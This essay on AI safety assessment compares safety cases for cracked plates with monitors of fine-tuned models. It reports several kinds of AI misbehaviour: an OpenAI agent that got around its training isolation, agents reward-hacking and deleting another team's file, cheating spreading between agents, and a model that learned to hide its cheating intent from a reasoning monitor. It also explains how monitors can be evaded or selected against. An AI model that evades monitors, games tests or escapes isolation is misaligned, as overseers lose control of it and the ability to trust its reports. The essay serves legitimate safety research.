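| Seven trait readings | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Median of zero | No | Partial |
| Evil persona vector | Partial | Untested | Partial | Partial | Unmeasured | No | Unknown |
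| Gradient-norm peak | Partial | Untested | Untested | No | Possibly | No | Unknown |
| Susceptibility | Partial | Untested | Partial | Partial | Unmeasured | No | Unknown |
| Robustness | Partial | No | No | No | Unmeasured | No | Unknown |
| Position on the Assistant Axis | Yes | No | Partial | No | One turn | No | Unknown |

The first six rows score "partial" on the first test because one misalignment rate covers several kinds of harm. The seven trait readings have the best-documented range of validity. They work for LoRA fine-tuning of a model that starts out well behaved, when the calibration runs include dangerous examples from the same model. A developer can check the training method and the calibration data beforehand, but needs a separate test of the starting model's behaviour because the readings only measure changes from that model.

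## Using such a number in a safety assessment

If a developer fine-tunes a model and the seven trait readings never trigger an alarm, someone still has to decide whether that is a good enough reason to release the model. In aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures can kill, companies justify such decisions with a safety case. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, describes safety cases as comprehensive, structured, evidence-based arguments about risk. OpenAI treats them as an ideal to work towards. It admits that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI models as for aircraft or reactors, because models become more complex in unplanned ways at each new level of capability.

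In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* explained how the company manages models from training to release. A model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), the reviews cover both the model and its safeguards, and OpenAI may stop training or withhold a model if the evidence falls short. A measured state variable could be part of that evidence.

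### Five steps, and how far they go today

An engineer's case for keeping a cracked plate in service has five steps. The engineer names the failure and the load, measures the crack, compares K with the toughness and leaves a margin, checks that the formula is valid for this plate, and sets the date of the next inspection. An assessor can attempt the same steps for a network:

| Step | Diverging training run | Errors on new data | Emergent misalignment |
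|---|---|---|---|
| Name the failure and the load | Yes | Yes | Partly, because one rate covers several kinds of harm |
| Measure the variable | Yes, for example the largest attention logit | Yes, with agreement between models or a certified radius | Yes, with the seven trait readings |
| Compare it with a critical value and a margin | Only roughly, because the threshold depends on the cause | Yes | Yes, after calibration on the same model |
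| Check the range of validity | Only if the cause is known | Yes for the radius, partly for agreement | Partly |
| Set the next inspection | No | No | No |

How much the gaps matter depends on the consequences of a failure. A diverging run wastes computing time, but the developer can usually go back to an earlier checkpoint, so a rough threshold may be good enough. But if a released model encourages violence, it has already done harm by the time anyone retrains it.

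For the trait monitor, a margin means setting the alarm below the level that counts as dangerous. If 6 per cent misaligned answers is dangerous, the alarm could go off at a predicted 4 per cent. The monitor would then miss fewer dangerous checkpoints but flag more safe ones. The assessor should choose the alarm level using calibration runs, because a level chosen after seeing the test results may fit only those results.

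Nobody can yet do the last step as engineers do, because none of these quantities has a growth law good enough to set a date. Instead, the assessor has to take readings often and repeat the assessment whenever the weights, the inputs or the way people use the model changes. How often to take readings depends on the training method. Readings every ten training steps track the gradual drift of LoRA fairly well, but with full fine-tuning they might miss the drift until it is over.

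The time people take to respond also matters. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training got around its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI has since built a central control that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. An alarm an hour before a failure would have come too late under the old arrangement, but the new control would leave ample time to act on it.

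### What it means when the monitor stays silent

In the main test by Nghiem and colleagues, the trait monitor missed 1.8 per cent of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 2.0 per cent of safe ones. Nearly half of the checkpoints in that test, 217 of 468, were dangerous. In ordinary use the share should be far lower. If it is 1 per cent, the same error rates would give these results for 100,000 checkpoints:

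| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 982 | 18 | 1,000 |
| Safe | 1,980 | 97,020 | 99,000 |

The monitor raises 2,962 flags, of which 982 are right, or about one in three. In the original test, 213 of 218 flags were right. The monitor is equally accurate in both cases, but here there are 99 safe checkpoints for every dangerous one, so even a low false positive rate produces many false alarms.

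Among the 97,038 checkpoints without a flag, 18 are dangerous, or about one in 5,400. Before taking any readings, the assessor would have put the chance at one in 100. The odds form of Bayes' rule gives the same answer in one line:

odds of danger without a flag = prior odds × miss rate/(1 − false positive rate)

Here that is (1/99) × 0.018/0.98, or about 0.00019.

This is good enough for deciding when to run the full set of questions. The developer would run them on about 3 per cent of checkpoints instead of all of them, and two thirds of those runs would turn out to be unnecessary. It is a much weaker basis for releasing a model without further tests, partly because the 1 per cent share of dangerous checkpoints is an assumption. If the share were one in 1,000, only about one flagged checkpoint in 21 would be dangerous, compared with one unflagged checkpoint in 54,000. An assessor has to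 estimate the share from the developer's own past runs, and a company that has rarely tested its checkpoints thoroughly will have little data for that estimate.

Several readings without an alarm from the same run are also weaker evidence of safety than they seem. If the monitor misses a problem at one checkpoint, it may well miss it at the next for the same reason, so the assessor can't multiply the miss rates together. Nghiem and colleagues allowed for this by resampling whole runs, of which there were only 36, to calculate their margins of error.

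### The conditions matter more than the error rate

Those margins are wide. The 95 per cent interval for the miss rate runs from 0.4 to 3.6 per cent. Changes in the model or the training method can push the miss rate far outside it. The next table keeps the assumption that 1 per cent of checkpoints are dangerous and, for simplicity, keeps the false positive rate at 2 per cent throughout:

| Conditions | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Unflagged checkpoints that are dangerous |
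|---|---|---|
| As in the main test, best case | 0.4% | 1 in 24,000 |
| As in the main test, central estimate | 1.8% | 1 in 5,400 |
| As in the main test, worst case | 3.6% | 1 in 2,700 |
| Full fine-tuning instead of LoRA | 21.5% | 1 in 450 |
| Larger Qwen model, recalibrated | 16.4% | 1 in 590 |
| Larger Qwen model, not recalibrated | 100% | 1 in 98 |

After the switch to full fine-tuning, no alarm from the monitor lowers the estimated chance of danger by a factor of four or five instead of 54. On the larger Qwen model without recalibration, the lack of an alarm is no evidence of safety.

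The assessor may also be unsure which row applies. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a new model resembles the uncalibrated Qwen, for which the monitor misses everything. The expected miss rate is then

0.95 × 1.8% + 0.05 × 100% = 6.7%

and one unflagged checkpoint in about 1,450 is dangerous. Three quarters of the expected misses come from that 5 per cent chance. Even a perfect monitor, with a miss rate of zero under normal conditions, would bring the total down only to 5 per cent. An assessor in this position would gain more from ten calibration runs on the new model than from a better monitor.

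A defensible claim would therefore consist mostly of conditions. The developer could state that the starting model passed the full set of questions, that the fine-tuning used LoRA, that the calibration runs used the same starting model and included dangerous runs, and that no reading crossed the alarm level. If at most 1 per cent of such checkpoints are dangerous, the chance that this one is dangerous is probably below one in 2,700. The claim would no longer apply if someone fine-tuned the model again by another method.

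Engineers can check the size rule for K with a ruler and a toughness value, but no similar check exists yet for neural networks. If the research plan in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* led to a working diagnostic, an assessor could use it to find out that a new model was outside the monitor's calibrated range before the monitor missed anything. For now, the only way to find the limits of that range is to try the monitor on more models.

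### Counting failures instead

An assessor could measure how often a system fails without using a state variable. This requires no theory of how the system works internally, and it works well for common failures, but rare failures take a great many trials to measure. If a failure has probability *p* in each trial, the chance of seeing none in *n* trials is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5 per cent when *np* is about 3, so *n* trials without a failure show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that a model fails in fewer than one conversation in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 conversations without a failure.

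Two models published in 2025 try to get more out of fewer trials. The first is by the philosopher Toby Ord and concerns agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps. The research organisation METR had measured how often agents succeed at tasks of different lengths, with length defined as the time a skilled person needs. Ord proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in each second. The probability of success at a task of length *t* is then

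success = 2^(−t/h)

where *h*, the half-life, is the length of task at which the agent succeeds half the time. A task of length 2*h* has a success rate of 25 per cent, and one of length 3*h* has 12.5 per cent. Setting the success rate to 99 per cent gives

t = h × log₂(1/0.99) ≈ 0.0145h

An agent with a half-life of ten hours could therefore do only tasks of up to about nine minutes with 99 per cent reliability. If the assumption is right, one measurement of *h* gives the success rate at every task length.

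METR estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, had a success rate of 50 per cent on 59-minute tasks and 80 per cent on tasks of about 15 minutes. From the first figure, Ord's formula predicts 80 per cent at 19 minutes, which is close but slightly optimistic. The formula fit human results less well, because people's success rates fell more slowly on long tasks than a constant risk implies. Ord later discussed a reanalysis in which the risk for AI agents also declined as a task went on.

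A declining risk changes the predicted success rate little near the half-life, but it greatly shortens the horizon at high reliability. One way to model it is to replace t/h in the formula with (t/h)^κ, where κ is less than 1. If κ is 0.7, the agent with a ten-hour half-life still succeeds half the time at ten hours, but its 99 per cent horizon shrinks about sixfold, from nine minutes to about 1.4. A safety case usually depends on this high-reliability end of the curve, where testers have the fewest failures to learn from.

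A risk that changes with time can also be a sign of a hidden variable, such as cracks in the machine part that an inspector records as "working". For an agent, the risk would fall over time if some tasks were much harder than their length suggests. The agent would fail most of those early, so the tasks still in progress later would mostly be easy. A direct measure of difficulty should then predict success better than length alone.

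The second model, by Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, deals with behaviour too rare to appear in testing. A tester might try 1,000 queries on a language model that will later answer a billion. For each test query, they estimated the probability that the language model would respond with a particular harmful behaviour, such as helping to synthesise a dangerous chemical. Even a probability of one in a million is measurable, because a language model assigns a probability to every possible piece of text.

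They then looked at how the highest probability in a set of queries grows with the size of the set. Under a standard result in the statistics of extremes, it should follow

−ln(highest probability) ≈ A/n^b

where *n* is the number of queries, and A and *b* come from fitting the highest few values. Suppose the worst of 1,000 queries has a probability of one in a million and the worst of 10,000 has one in 100,000. The left-hand side falls from 13.8 to 11.5, so each tenfold increase in queries multiplies it by 0.83. Among a million queries, the worst should have a probability of about one in 3,000. Jones and colleagues found that such forecasts worked for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested.

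Engineers use the same branch of statistics for steel that fails by cleavage. In both cases, the forecast assumes that the larger sample comes from the same distribution as the smaller one. But a plate made by a different process may have kinds of weak spots that the test specimens lacked, and users trying to cause harm may send queries unlike any in the test set.

### Cheating rates for agents

The largest public set of failure rates for current agents comes from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Its reward hacking test measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats at ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 per cent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports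 that the highest rate was 62.8 per cent, for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

Differences this large are useful to anyone choosing between models, and no internal measurement described so far could have predicted them. But an average over 25 scenarios doesn't show how much the rate varies between them. A model that cheated in 20 per cent of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would also score 0.8 per cent. A customer whose work resembled that one scenario would see cheating at 25 times the published rate.

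Low rates are also sensitive to mistakes in detecting cheating. Testers usually rely on people or other AI models to spot it, and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, notes that both can be unreliable. Suppose an agent cheats in 8 of 1,000 runs, and the judge catches all 8 but also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the honest runs. The judge then reports about 18 cheats, more than twice the true number. Efroni builds shortcuts into the tasks so that a program can detect when an agent takes one. This gives the tester an exact count for those shortcuts, but not for ones that nobody planted.

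### A rate under one load is not a rate under another

An engineer who has measured the 40-millimetre crack in the plate from earlier sections can calculate that the plate will break at about 200 megapascals, without loading it beyond 150. A record of how often similar plates break at 150 megapascals would not let the engineer calculate this or explain why some of them broke.

Failure rates for agents have the same limitation, and a change of load can alter them drastically. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments in which 20,111 agents, based on six leading models, could see what their teammates had submitted. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone cheated 94 per cent of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat, 34 per cent of the agents that saw it still cheated.

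The effect also lasted beyond the task. Vaid gave agents a new problem with no record of earlier submissions, so they all faced the same immediate conditions. The cheating rate was 70 per cent among agents that had previously seen an accepted cheat and 32 per cent among those that had seen only an empty record. An agent's history changes its behaviour, much as an earlier overload changes how fast a crack grows. A rate that combines agents with different histories therefore fails the sufficiency test.

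In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. Testers could predict the total number of cheaters from these two rates and the number of agents with cheating neighbours. Exposure to cheating is therefore a plausible state variable for a group of agents, and testers could check this by comparing groups with equal exposure but different models or tasks.

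Direct rates and state variables therefore work best together. The trait monitor already depends on a direct rate, since Nghiem and colleagues calibrated it against graded answers. When they had a second AI model regrade the answers from the test runs, it classified all 36 runs as dangerous or safe exactly as the first had. A state variable could add predictions for conditions that nobody has tried, but assessors should rely on it for this only once such predictions have proved correct.

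### Training against the measurement

Unlike a crack, a network might change its behaviour in response to being measured, if developers use the measurement in training. For example, if they add the harmlessness reading to the training loss, training pushes the model towards readings that look safe. The loss could fall because the model becomes less harmful, or because its harmful processing moves to directions that the monitor doesn't measure.

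There are many ways to take the second route. In the two-activation example from the previous section, the direction was (0.8, 0.6) and activations of (2, 1) gave a reading of 2.2. Activations of (−1, 5) are very different but give the same reading. Some of the models that Nghiem and colleagues studied have 4,096 activations at the layer they monitored. Seven readings leave at least 4,089 independent directions in which those activations can change without affecting any reading.

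In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found evidence of this problem with a different monitor. A second model read the written reasoning of a model in training and often detected plans to cheat at programming tasks. When the researchers penalised the first model for such reasoning, it learned to cheat without writing down its intention, and the monitor then detected less cheating than there was.

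A similar problem can arise without deception. QK-layernorm keeps the attention logits small, so developers can't use them as a warning of the rounding failures that can still occur. With activation capping, developers likewise can no longer use a low reading on the Assistant Axis to detect that a model is drifting into another character. Developers who use a quantity to control a network therefore need a different one to monitor it.

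The usual reply to the objection is that a measurement can be kept out of training. Nghiem and colleagues did this by fixing the seven directions before fine-tuning began and leaving the readings out of the training loss. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that they don't end up in training data. A network that has never been under pressure to pass the monitor is much closer to the case of the crack, and error rates measured on other such networks are a reasonable guide to the monitor's error rate on it.

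Keeping the measurement out of the loss is not quite enough, however, because developers also choose between models. Suppose a recipe for fine-tuning always produces a dangerous model, which the monitor misses 1.8 per cent of the time. The developer discards each flagged model, starts again with a new random seed, and releases the first one that passes. If the misses are independent, the chance of a false pass within 40 attempts is

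1 − 0.982^40 ≈ 52%

If a developer keeps training new versions of a model until one passes the monitor, the developer is in effect searching for a model that the monitor gets wrong, even if no training step uses the monitor's reading. A safety case should therefore report how many versions failed before this one passed. After a flag, the developer should find out what was wrong with the data or the method before training another version.

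A capable model might also recognise a test and behave well only during it. Nghiem and colleagues read activations on neutral questions partly because such questions give the model less to react to than questions about its intentions. But they did not test their monitor on models that recognise evaluations or that behave harmfully only in response to a trigger, and they exclude both from their claims. An assessor who suspects either would have to build models with that property and measure how many the monitor misses.
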